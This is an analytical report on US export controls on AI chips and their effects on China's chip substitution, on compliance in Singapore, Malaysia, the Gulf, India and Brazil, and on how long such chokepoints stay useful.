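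*Chinese Public Expect to be Treated as Equals in Trade* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026) reports a survey of 2,506 Chinese adults, conducted for the Carter Center and Emory University between October 2025 and January 2026. When asked how China should respond to American limits on chip exports, 40 per cent preferred restricting exports of rare earths, a group of metals whose supply China dominates. Another 35 per cent preferred more investment in Chinese chips, 21 per cent favoured getting round the limits through third countries, and 4 per cent favoured negotiation.

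The researchers think this preference for harming the United States over building chips may express frustration. But rare-earth restrictions had also just given Beijing leverage in the 2025 trade war, so respondents who weren't frustrated could have chosen them as the best available means of retaliation. The gap between the two leading answers is small, and 56 per cent chose one of the two options that would bring China more chips, so there is public support for both substitution and evasion. The survey cannot show how much of that support would disappear if people thought the controls were fair.

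### Why Beijing refused the H20 and the H200

Chinese officials were steering companies away from Nvidia well before the sales resumed. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that regulators were discouraging purchases of the H20, but companies kept buying it in large quantities until Washington stopped the sales in April 2025.

When Washington relented on H20 sales in July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that China would get only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. In August the *Financial Times* reported that senior Chinese leaders had found the remarks insulting and that regulators had then moved to discourage H20 purchases. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter ending in October.

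This is the most direct evidence that resentment affected Chinese purchases, but it rests on anonymous sources. Lutnick's remark was rude, but Beijing also learned from it that Washington was selling chips to keep China dependent, which was a good reason to refuse them even for an official who took no offence. According to The Business Times, Phelix Lee, an analyst at Morningstar, thinks Jensen Huang also alerted Beijing to the risk of relying on foreign technology when he lobbied for sales to China by arguing that they would preserve America's lead.

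China's public reason for moving away from American chips was security. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to ask whether the H20 chip had back doors, hidden features that would let outsiders track a chip or shut it down. Nvidia said it did not. The worry had some basis, since members of the US Congress had proposed requiring exported chips to report their location.

The H200 met similar resistance. After President Trump approved its sale in December 2025, Chinese companies waited several months for permission to order it, and then received permission only for specific institutions and uses, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* (2026). In July 2026 *The Information* reported that Chinese officials would let Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy limited numbers for training AI models. For inference, or running trained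 models, officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese chips. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for import approval, while several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

Nvidia's accounts are hard to reconcile with a stockpile of that size. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). At about $27,000 each, the price Reuters reported in December 2025, that would be roughly 90,000 chips. The stockpile might include chips from earlier quarters or chips that Nvidia had not yet counted as sold, or the two anonymous sources for it might be wrong. In November Nvidia said it was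 no longer shipping these products to China but gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. A Georgetown University researcher cited in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) thought China had refused most deliveries by then.

Chinese companies still wanted American chips, and the Chinese state, rather than a boycott by offended customers, held the chips back. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of the RTX Pro 5500, a weaker Nvidia card that American rules still allowed, worth over $35 billion at list price (The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*). Buyers may have inflated their orders, because one source said Nvidia had told partners they might receive only 5 to 10 per cent of what they requested. But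 the unofficial price of an H200 server in China also roughly tripled in the year to October 2026, a further sign of demand.

Beijing's exceptions make most sense as a way to protect Chinese chipmakers in the part of the market where they can compete. It allowed some H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and tried to keep inference for Chinese suppliers. Anger at the United States does not obviously explain this division. Fear of back doors does not either, because a back door would be as dangerous in a training cluster as anywhere else, though that fear does fit the stricter rules for state-funded data centres.

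Fear of another cut-off can explain the refusal of Nvidia's H200 chips only if Beijing was thinking further ahead. In the short term, a company that expects to lose access should buy as much as it can, because chips already in China would keep working after a cut-off. Chinese chipmakers did this with foreign tools, some of which were probably still awaiting installation in 2024, according to Allen. In the longer term, China needs its own suppliers in case Washington changes its mind again, and those suppliers need customers who write software for their chips. A large supply of H200s would have kept those customers on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform.

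The protectionist explanation also has a problem. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said in autumn 2026 that demand in China exceeded what Huawei could supply, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. If Huawei can sell everything it makes, keeping out Nvidia doesn't increase its sales this year. Excluding Nvidia may still let Huawei charge more, and it pushes programmers towards Chinese software. Beijing may also have wanted something to concede in trade talks.

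Whatever the motive, refusing the chips meant giving up a lot of computing power. *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) estimates that Huawei's Ascend 910C has 60 to 70 per cent of the inference performance of Nvidia's H100. The H200 has the same raw computing power as the H100 and faster memory. On those figures, matching the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would take at least 860,000 to 1 million of the Huawei chips, more than the total number of AI chips Huawei shipped in 2025.

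Worry about dependence seems to explain better than anger why China's government gave up so much computing power during a shortage. It began discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's chips before Lutnick's remarks, continued after Washington offered a better chip, and pressed least where China most needed Nvidia. But its earlier guidance had not stopped companies from buying the H20, and the tougher line of August 2025 did. Lutnick's insulting remarks may have helped to harden the policy, as may the American cut-off in April.

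### Chip production in late 2026

Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). Nine of the 11 Chinese chipmakers that IDC tracks increased their shipments.

Some of Huawei's recent chips contained foreign-made parts. In 2025 Allen reported that companies acting for Huawei had got TSMC to make more than 2 million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip, before TSMC stopped supplying them in late 2024. This was enough for about a million 910C chips, which use two dies each. Huawei also bought large amounts of memory from Samsung. Some of the growth in "domestic" supply therefore came from evasion and stockpiling.

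SMIC makes Huawei's advanced chips without extreme-ultraviolet lithography by repeating steps on older machines, which takes longer and creates more defects. In February 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the yield of Huawei's latest AI chips, the share that work, was close to 40 per cent, up from about 20 per cent a year earlier. Neither company publishes yields, so outsiders can only guess how much they have improved since. SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its factories were close to full, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026), a report in the state-run newspaper Global Times. SMIC also makes many simpler chips, so its revenue is a poor guide to how many AI chips it produces. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, predicted a severe shortage of capacity in 2027 that would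 last until at least the middle of 2028.

Memory may be an even tighter limit. AI accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor so that the processor can read data quickly. Two South Korean companies and an American one make nearly all of it, and Washington restricted sales to China in December 2024. By September 2026, a shortage was pushing up the prices of Chinese AI chips, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). Huawei raised its quoted price for the Ascend 950DT by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000 (China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026)). That is well above the $27,000 reported for an H200 in late 2025, though memory has become more expensive since then.

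Huawei has designed its own memory for the 950 series. CXMT, China's leading maker of ordinary memory chips, was preparing to produce HBM3, a fairly recent type of high-bandwidth memory, in late 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026).

Lithography is further behind the government's schedule. In November 2026 Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's main lithography company, exhibited a model of a new "dry" machine. This is a simpler type than the immersion machines that were due by 2025 under the 2015 roadmap. A laboratory in Shenzhen has reportedly built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine with the help of former ASML engineers and parts from old ASML equipment. It had not yet produced a working chip when Reuters described it in December 2025.

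Huawei's planned chips trail Nvidia's in computing speed. The Ascend 980, due in 2029, should perform 7.2 quadrillion operations a second in a common low-precision format, compared with 17.5 quadrillion for Nvidia's current Rubin chip, according to the Russian business site Inc. The Huawei chip should have a third more memory than Rubin and read it faster, which matters a great deal for inference, but Nvidia will have released newer chips by 2029.

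Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910Cs, while Nvidia's comparable GB200 system links 72 processors. The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's system had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's and used almost four times as much electricity. China can generate plenty of electricity, but it is short of chips, and this method needs more than five times as many.

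### Why estimates of China's share conflict

Researchers disagree widely about domestic chips' share of the Chinese market. IDC counted about 4 million accelerators shipped in China in 2025, including 2.2 million from Nvidia and 1.65 million from Chinese companies, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). In the first half of 2026, IDC counted 2.008 million. Nvidia's share had fallen to 34 per cent and the five largest Chinese suppliers together had 47 per cent, so the total Chinese share was between 47 and 66 per cent, depending on who sold the rest.

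The market researcher TrendForce (2025) forecast that Chinese companies would take about half of the high-end market in 2026. Eight months later, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) put the figure at nearly 90 per cent.

| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | Accelerators shipped | 2025 | 41% |
| IDC | Accelerators shipped | First half of 2026 | 47% to 66% |
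| Bloomberg Intelligence | Companies' accelerator budgets | June 2026 | 30% |
| TrendForce | High-end AI chips | 2026 forecast | Nearly 90% |
| Morgan Stanley | Self-sufficiency in AI chips | 2025, and forecast for the end of the decade | 42%, rising to 70% |

Much of the conflict comes from what each organisation counts. TrendForce covers only high-end chips and considered H200 deliveries highly uncertain. IDC did not say which Nvidia products it included or whether it counted smuggled ones. Huang said in May that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market was zero, presumably counting only advanced chips sold officially. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* forecasts 2.12 million Chinese "high-end cloud" accelerators for 2026, up 136 per cent. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, little more than half of IDC's total.

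If Nvidia's chips cost more on average, Chinese companies' share should also be smaller when measured by value than by units. An overall share hides differences between uses. Nvidia still leads in training the most advanced models, for example (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*).

Even an accurate share would say little about whether China has enough chips. Suppose that Chinese companies shipped about 1.64 million in 2025, in line with IDC's count, and that their shipments grow by 83 per cent in 2026, as TrendForce expects. The result is

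1.64 million × 1.83 ≈ 3.0 million chips.

If those chips are 90 per cent of the market, the whole market is

3.0 million ÷ 0.9 ≈ 3.3 million chips.

China would then receive about 17 per cent fewer chips than the 4 million of 2025, even though its companies' share had more than doubled. The exact figure is unreliable because the calculation combines IDC's count of all accelerators with TrendForce's forecasts for high-end ones, but TrendForce's own percentages also imply a decline. Tom's Hardware reports that TrendForce put Chinese companies' share at 45 per cent in 2025. If that share doubles while their shipments grow by only 83 per cent, total shipments must fall by about 8 per cent.

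IDC instead expects total shipments to grow by 19 per cent in 2026, to about 4.8 million. Three million Chinese chips would be about 63 per cent of that market, which is within the range for the first half of the year. The same output could be 90 per cent of the shrinking market in the other count, and the difference depends mainly on how many Nvidia products the researcher includes. Neither count adjusts for quality, and replacing an H200 with a weaker Chinese chip reduces computing power but not the number of chips.

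### Did the controls backfire?

Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, argues that the controls created the competitor they were meant to hold back. Companies cannot plan large investments around chips that the next rule change might take away, so many Chinese firms turned to suppliers they could count on. Huawei gained a protected market, money for research and customers who adapted their software to its products. Shivakumar and colleagues think the controls may have achieved what decades of Chinese industrial policy could not. The timing supports this view, since Chinese tools and AI chips won many more customers after the controls than during the earlier years of generous subsidies.

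Castro attributes the damage to uncertainty about export controls rather than to their unfairness, so fairer export controls that kept changing would presumably do the same damage. Castro's think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, receives money from corporations, some of which may want to sell to China, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

Allen makes the best case that the controls delayed China. China made some of its fastest progress in solar cells and electric cars, where the United States imposed no export controls and foreign companies sometimes helped. Tesla, for example, trained Chinese suppliers and workers who later helped its competitors. Foreign toolmakers gave Chinese chipmakers similar help, including contract research on advanced production, until the October 2022 rules stopped much of it. Without controls, Huawei could have kept using TSMC's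 factories while Chinese data centres filled with Nvidia's best chips. Even then, Beijing could have subsidised its own chip industry and ordered companies to buy from it.

Some of the evidence for a slowdown is weaker than it looks. Shivakumar and colleagues note that Chinese chip output fell by 9.8 per cent in 2022 after the controls, but the United States introduced its main rules only in October of that year. The shortages of 2026 are better evidence, because Chinese companies have money and eager customers but still cannot make enough advanced chips.

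Both sides can be partly right. US limits on sales of finished chips gave Huawei customers, while limits on chipmaking tools, memory and access to TSMC made it hard for Huawei to supply them. The controls probably sped up the adoption of Chinese chips but held back their quality and number. If so, the United States might have slowed substitution most by selling China good chips while withholding the means to make them. The H200 policy came close to that, but it could work only if Beijing let the chips in.

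Allen concludes that no change in American policy would now persuade China to stop replacing foreign chipmaking equipment, and observers quoted by Global Times say the replacement of foreign chips is irreversible whatever the United States does. That may be true in 2026, but it was not necessarily true in 2017, before the ZTE ban, when Chinese companies mostly ignored their government's appeals to buy domestic chips. If American policy had been more predictable, these companies might have stayed content with foreign suppliers for longer, even if the government still wanted them to switch.

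## How Southeast Asia, the Gulf, India and Brazil answer chip controls

China could refuse Nvidia's chips because Huawei and other Chinese companies sold alternatives. Malaysia, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have no company like Huawei. All three want large AI data centres, and American rules restrict them even though they are not the target.

A government in this position can tell its companies to comply and hope the licences arrive quickly. It can offer investment or military help in exchange for easier access. It can ignore traders who pass chips on to China, which has few consequences until Washington notices. It can also buy Chinese chips or fund its own chip industry, which takes many years. If resentment turns third countries against the controls, we should see them police diversion less, order Huawei's chips or put new money into local ones.

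### The tiers of January 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule probably offended more governments than any other American chip control, because it ranked every country. It put Singapore, Malaysia, India, Brazil and the UAE in a large middle group, below the 18 exempt partners, and gave each country in that group a default allowance of 790 million units of total processing performance, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). That is about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A government could get up to twice that allowance by making security commitments to Washington.

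Companies from the United States and some allied countries could get approval more easily. According to Mondaq, a single approval let them build data centres almost anywhere, as long as they kept at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain partner countries.

BIS abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The caps never limited anyone's purchases, so it is impossible to tell from this episode whether resentment would have led to evasion. Governments may have learned that complaining works, but the Trump administration also preferred to trade access country by country. The president arrived in Saudi Arabia on the day of the announcement, and an AI agreement with the UAE followed that week.

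### An exemption for American companies

The November 2026 rule singles out fewer countries, but its exemption for American-owned companies treats buyers in the same country unequally. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter supplying an Amazon data centre in São Paulo need only file monthly reports listing the parties, their ultimate parents, the product and the quantity. The exporter has to apply to BIS and wait before sending the same chips to a Brazilian-owned competitor.

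ABES, an association of about 2,000 Brazilian software and technology companies, complains that companies competing for the same customers will now face different procedures for buying equipment, according to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026). Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, told CNA for *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* that he expects the rule to hurt buyers who want to own chips, such as telecoms operators and research institutes, more than firms that rent from an American cloud provider. The rule thus steers customers towards American companies, whether or not Washington intended this.

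The United States justifies the rule by citing the risk of diversion, according to the rule's text as quoted in Último Segundo's *EUA passam a exigir licença para venda de chips avançados ao Brasil* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had regularly been among the ten largest importers of advanced American AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies. An American parent company is also easier to punish than a foreign one, because American courts can reach its executives and bank accounts.

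This argument is stronger for Malaysia than for Brazil. Washington cited the fast growth of Brazilian data centres and Huawei's cloud business there but did not accuse Brazil of deliberately diverting chips, according to Exame. India is not among the five, although C4ADS traced some smuggled chips through it. American nationality does not guarantee honesty either, as the charges against a co-founder of California's Super Micro suggest. But the buyer in that alleged scheme was a Southeast Asian company, which would now need a licence.

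BIS gave data-centre operators a further grievance by reinterpreting an older rule. Since 2023 it had required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters. It now says this always covered chips in other countries if a Chinese company was renting more than half of a data centre's computing power. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS advises companies that read the phrase more narrowly to report their own violations. Operators in Johor had built businesses on the narrower reading, which BIS's earlier advice seemed to support.

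### Singapore

The day after BIS released the rule, Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that "we are not here to implement or enforce the export controls of other countries". In the same interview, he said he wanted businesses in Singapore to comply with those controls and offered to help American officials check how companies were using their chips (CNA, *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed*).

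Singapore will not seize a server merely because an American regulation forbids the sale, but it can prosecute a trader who lies about where the server is going, because that breaks Singapore's own law. In February 2025 police raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, and prosecutors charged three men with fraud in a case worth $390 million, according to Malay Mail's *Malaysia to boost export controls following US scrutiny* (2025). Mondaq's *The United States And Singapore Signal More Robust Export Control Enforcement* (2025) reports that the men allegedly declared Malaysia as the final destination when the servers may have been going elsewhere.

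Singapore let BIS inspect Megaspeed's premises in June 2025. Singapore police separately found that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, had knowingly given them inaccurate information. She received a stern warning and a ban on re-entering the country, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*.

Such access is valuable to Washington. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, argue that tracking chips owned by a foreign company may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments, because investigators need company records and may need to visit the site. Even a visit can fail if the servers on display are fake. American prosecutors allege that the Super Micro defendants set up non-working replica servers, with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to deceive inspectors.

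Most of the chip trade that worries US officials never physically enters Singapore. Customers billed there provided 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the third quarter of 2024, while chips shipped there accounted for less than 1 per cent, according to The Business Times' *Singapore can manage impact of US chip curbs on transhipments*. Singapore's government says it knows how data centres in the country use their chips, but it has much less information about chips that Singapore companies buy for use elsewhere.

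On 24 November, Wong said the two countries were working on a way for the United States to do its own enforcement. Asked whether Washington had helped Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed, he said Singapore had requested information and "not all of it was forthcoming", according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. Any delay in the investigation may therefore not be due only to Singapore's reluctance.

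Wong defends this cooperation by citing Singapore's reputation as a trusted business hub, and his ministers are trying to preserve local companies' access to American chips. He has not said that the rule is fair. In Hurd's terms, this is compliance out of self-interest.

### Malaysia

In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister at the time, Zafrul Aziz, said that Washington had asked his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. He set up a task force but warned that enforcement "might sound easy, but it's not", Malay Mail reported.

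Two months later, on 19 May, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would deploy 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips by 2026 as part of a national AI project. BIS had warned days earlier that using these chips anywhere could break American rules. Teo's office withdrew her remarks about Huawei the next day without giving a reason, and the trade ministry described the project as a private initiative. American pressure most likely explains the retreat. Even if the plan had gone ahead, 3,000 Ascend chips would have been a small hedge for a country importing tens of thousands of Nvidia chips.

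On 14 July 2025 Malaysia began to require permits for exporting American AI chips or moving them through the country. Earlier that month Washington had threatened a 25 per cent tariff on Malaysian goods and warned about goods rerouted through third countries, according to the journalist Ying Xian Wong's *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips*. The permits did not restrict data centres that kept their chips in Malaysia. Bernama's *MITI’s AI chip export rule has no impact on Malaysia data centres* reported that the investment bank MIDF saw "zero impact" on them and hoped the measure would placate Washington. Malaysia could therefore please the United States with almost no harm to its own industry, and Chinese companies could go on renting chips in Johor.

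The November 2026 rule directly threatens that business. Johari Abdul Ghani, the current trade minister, nevertheless told operators to follow it. He said that anyone who wants American chips has to accept American rules, and that whoever is willing to comply can buy them (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*). His statement comes close to accepting that the United States has a right to set the terms, although a minister whose country has no comparable alternative supplier might say the same whatever he believed. On 25 November the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, also promised, "We will comply", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

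The government has been less consistent about diversion. On 12 November, Johari said that some tenants of Malaysian data centres had imported and then re-exported chips, but that he had no plans to investigate Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix (The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026)). The next day, his ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix had re-exported chips, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026). By 18 November, Johari was saying he had seen no documents showing that tenants had traded chips.

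After the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, Malaysia's investment authority prepared a notice advising data centres not to host or serve them (AFP's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*). The trade ministry admitted in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) that it still had no details of the data centre operators' customers in China. Operators had never had to disclose them, and those that only provide space and electricity may not know who is using the chips. An observer could easily mistake the ministry's lack of information for a decision not to investigate, though it may also have been convenient. The government plans to require disclosure through a bill it expects to introduce in 2027.

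Malaysia has a lot to lose. Data centres and cloud projects accounted for 123.5 billion ringgit (about S$39 billion), or 35 per cent, of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. Across all industries, American investors accounted for about 60 billion ringgit and Chinese investors for 38 billion, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). The Malaysian bank CIMB estimates that the rule would reduce economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 of a percentage point in its worst case, with six months of disruption and a quarter of construction postponed. Losing American chips altogether would presumably reduce growth by much more.

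### The Gulf states

The UAE answered chip controls by bargaining for access. In July 2026 BIS moved it into a group of countries usually reserved for close allies. The UAE government, the Emirati technology company G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight large American companies no longer need licences for AI chips. The Commerce Department cited the UAE's help against Iran and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Under an earlier agreement, the UAE had also promised to match its own AI projects with investment in American data infrastructure (Mondaq, 2026, *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*).

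Malaysia could fairly object that the UAE has been a well-known transit point for goods going to Iran and Russia. BIS answers that the UAE has committed to preventing diversion. The difference in treatment is also limited, because other private companies in the UAE still need licences for advanced chips. Even G42 and Core42 have approval for only 270 days, after which they must become "U.S. companies" or apply again, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026).

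The Emirati company G42 promised in 2023 to phase out Chinese hardware. Saudi Arabia has taken a similar path, and in November 2025 Washington allowed its state-backed company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The Emirati and Saudi governments could make these deals without thinking the controls fair. In return they offered money and political support, which Brazil or Thailand would find hard to match.

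### India and Brazil

India distinguishes more openly than the other countries between rules it helped to agree and rules Washington made alone. It has joined three of the four multilateral export control regimes and applied to join the fourth, the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Bhandari writes in *Export Controls* that India prefers these regimes partly because they target no particular country. India has not joined the American-led coalition of 39 countries that restricts exports to Russia. When Washington punished Indian firms for trading with Russia, the Indian government considered them innocent because they had broken neither Indian nor multilateral rules.

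India's customs service applies one set of controls and declines to apply another. This fits better than anything in Southeast Asia with the theory that legitimacy affects compliance. But refusing to trade with Russia would also cost India much more, and Bhandari notes that wartime markups may have attracted Indian defence companies. Some firms did not know they were breaking American rules.

India's memory of being denied reactors and rocket engines supports its policy of self-reliance, but India still seeks American technology. Licensed American exports to India are worth less than $200 million a year. Bhandari thinks this is most likely because many companies expect difficulty or refusal and so do not apply. India's government has responded with technology partnerships and negotiations over export rules.

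Brazil's official response to the November rule was mild. The government said the rule "is not a ban" but a requirement for authorisation, and it set up a task force under two ministers to measure the effect. ABES wants negotiations with Washington. In *Entre Washington e Pequim* (Antonelli, 2026), the director of Atlantos, a Brazilian institute, accepts the security argument but objects that the listing signals distrust and limits Brazil's freedom to decide about its own infrastructure. Brazil also has practical reasons to avoid taking sides, because China has been its largest trading partner since 2009 and a data-centre complex linked to ByteDance is under construction in the north-east.

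### Sovereign AI on American chips

Many governments call their response to dependence on foreign technology "sovereign AI", meaning computing power and models that the country controls. Most of the money they had committed by late 2026 came from programmes that began before the November rule.

| Country | Programme | Public money | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Chip incentives, 2021 | About $10 billion | Mainly packaging plants and factories for older types of chip |
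| India | AI Mission, 2024 | About $1.2 billion | Research, training and cheap access to processors, mostly American designs |
| Singapore | AI investment plan, 2024 | More than S$1 billion over five years | Computing power, training and industry support |
| Brazil | National AI plan, 2024 | 23 billion reais (about $4 billion) over four years | Research, public services and a supercomputer |
| Malaysia | Licence for Arm's chip designs, 2025 | $250 million over ten years | Designs that Malaysian companies can adapt |

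The timing makes it unlikely that the recent American rules prompted this spending. India announced its chip incentives ten months before the first American controls on AI chips. Malaysia signed its agreement with Arm, a British chip designer, two months after the tiered rule appeared, but a plan of that size would have taken longer to negotiate.

These programmes also replace much less foreign technology than the word "sovereign" implies. A national data centre full of Nvidia chips can keep a country's data out of foreign hands and protect the country from an American cloud company's prices, but it still depends on BIS for its next shipment. Even installed chips may need a new authorisation if their owner starts supplying large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company. India's chip incentives come closer to domestic substitution, but the largest factory they support will make chips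 several generations behind Nvidia's AI chips.

A government that bought Huawei's chips would not need American permission, but it would depend on China. In September 2025, Asia Financial's *China May be Hit by Malaysia’s Move to Slow Data Centre Growth* described Chinese chips as still inferior for developing leading models. They have improved since, but Huawei cannot meet demand even in China, so a government angry enough to switch might have trouble getting enough of them.

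### Companies caught between two laws

A Malaysian data centre that rents a large amount of computing power to a Chinese company needs an American licence by mid-February 2027. Without one, it risks losing future chip shipments if it keeps the customer, and it may face penalties from China if it drops the customer.

Chinese law became riskier for such companies in 2026. A Chinese court ruled that obeying a foreign restriction is no defence against a breach-of-contract claim, and China's highest court published the case as a model for others (Casares-Lauritsen, *Where Counter-Sanctions Liability Actually Lives*, 2026). In April, a government decree let the justice ministry forbid companies to carry out foreign measures it considers improper. Companies that disobey such a ban can face fines and frozen assets (Mondaq, *Caught In The Crossfire*, 2026). In May, the commerce ministry issued its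 first order blocking a foreign measure.

A second April decree makes checking customers harder. According to Mondaq's *Two Regulations, One Direction* (2026), the decree links the collection of supply-chain information inside China to the country's data and national-security laws, so an audit that breaks those laws now carries more risk. But the American rule requires exporters to find out whether Chinese companies own or control a data centre's customers.

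Casares-Lauritsen finds that a company's civil liability is greatest where it goes beyond what foreign law clearly requires and China can reach its assets or staff. An operator with all its property in Johor therefore has less to fear than a cloud company with offices in Shanghai. In Okun and Viterale's *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*, Greg Poling of CSIS summed up the American message as "you can't have Chinese customers, period". The rule is narrower than that, because it allows smaller amounts of computing power without a licence. A company that cut off every Chinese customer would therefore be doing more than the law demands, which would increase its exposure in China.

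Beijing threatened to use these powers in May 2025, when it warned that companies applying the American restrictions on Huawei's chips could be breaking Chinese law. On 17 November 2026 the commerce ministry accused Washington of interfering in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and promised countermeasures if Washington persisted with the new rule (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*). If companies in Southeast Asia start to resist the rule, fear of these penalties will be as plausible an explanation as resentment of Washington.

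### Complaint with compliance

So far, governments that object to the chip controls have complained but mostly complied. Singapore, Malaysia and Brazil have all sought clarification or better access, but none has ordered its companies to disobey the controls. Britain and France did give such orders during the pipeline dispute of 1982, when European companies already had the turbines and compressors they wanted to sell. A Malaysian data centre, by contrast, needs its next delivery from Nvidia, and the Malaysian government cannot order an American company to ship.

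Compliance also requires little of governments, which can promise cooperation while exporters apply for licences and data centres identify their customers. When BIS reviews applications, it will consider each country's export controls and help with enforcement, which gives governments a reason to be visibly helpful. They can still hope to change the rule, since BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

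Self-interest explains most of this behaviour. Malaysia introduced its permits under the threat of tariffs, and looked more closely at Speedmatrix after the scandal drew American attention to the company. Such compliance may weaken when American attention shifts. Singapore's longer record of investigations gives more reason to expect continued help.

A government that quietly stopped complying would be much harder to detect than one that officially refused, and by early December governments had had less than three weeks to respond. Some countries also lack the means to enforce a control, whatever they think of it. Thailand has not fully implemented its export-control system, and Indonesia has no dedicated system, according to CNA. Chips could leak through either country even if no one in its government thought the American rule was unjust.

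## How long a chokepoint stays useful

A chokepoint's useful life runs from the start of denial until smuggled goods and domestic substitutes meet enough of the target's need that denial no longer gives leverage. Malaysia and Brazil have mostly obeyed chip controls they dislike, but a grudging government could still let a few more chips through each year, and a resentful target could build its own chips a little faster. Either would shorten the chokepoint's useful life.

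### A simple model

Suppose that evasion meets a constant share L of the target's need. Domestic producers meet a share D at the start and add g percentage points a year. If the supplier state loses its leverage when the total reaches a threshold θ, the chokepoint lasts for

T = (θ − L − D) / g years.

Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is 70 per cent, leakage is 15 per cent and domestic supply is 10 per cent. Domestic producers then have 45 points to make up, which takes 5.6 years at 8 points a year. If perceived illegitimacy adds 10 points of leakage, the chokepoint lasts 4.4 years. If it instead speeds domestic growth to 10 points a year, the chokepoint lasts 4.5 years. If it does both, the chokepoint lasts 3.5 years.

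This version assumes that the target's need stays the same, but the need for AI chips keeps growing. Suppose the target needs 100 units in the first year and n more units each year after that, while smugglers bring in a fixed number of units. Domestic producers are then chasing a threshold that rises by 0.7n units a year, and the original case becomes

T = 45 / (8 − 0.7n) years.

| Effect of illegitimacy | Need stays constant | Need grows by 5 units a year | Need grows by 10 units a year |
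|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 years | 10.0 years | 45.0 years |
| More leakage | 4.4 years | 7.8 years | 35.0 years |
| Faster domestic growth | 4.5 years | 6.9 years | 15.0 years |
| Both | 3.5 years | 5.4 years | 11.7 years |

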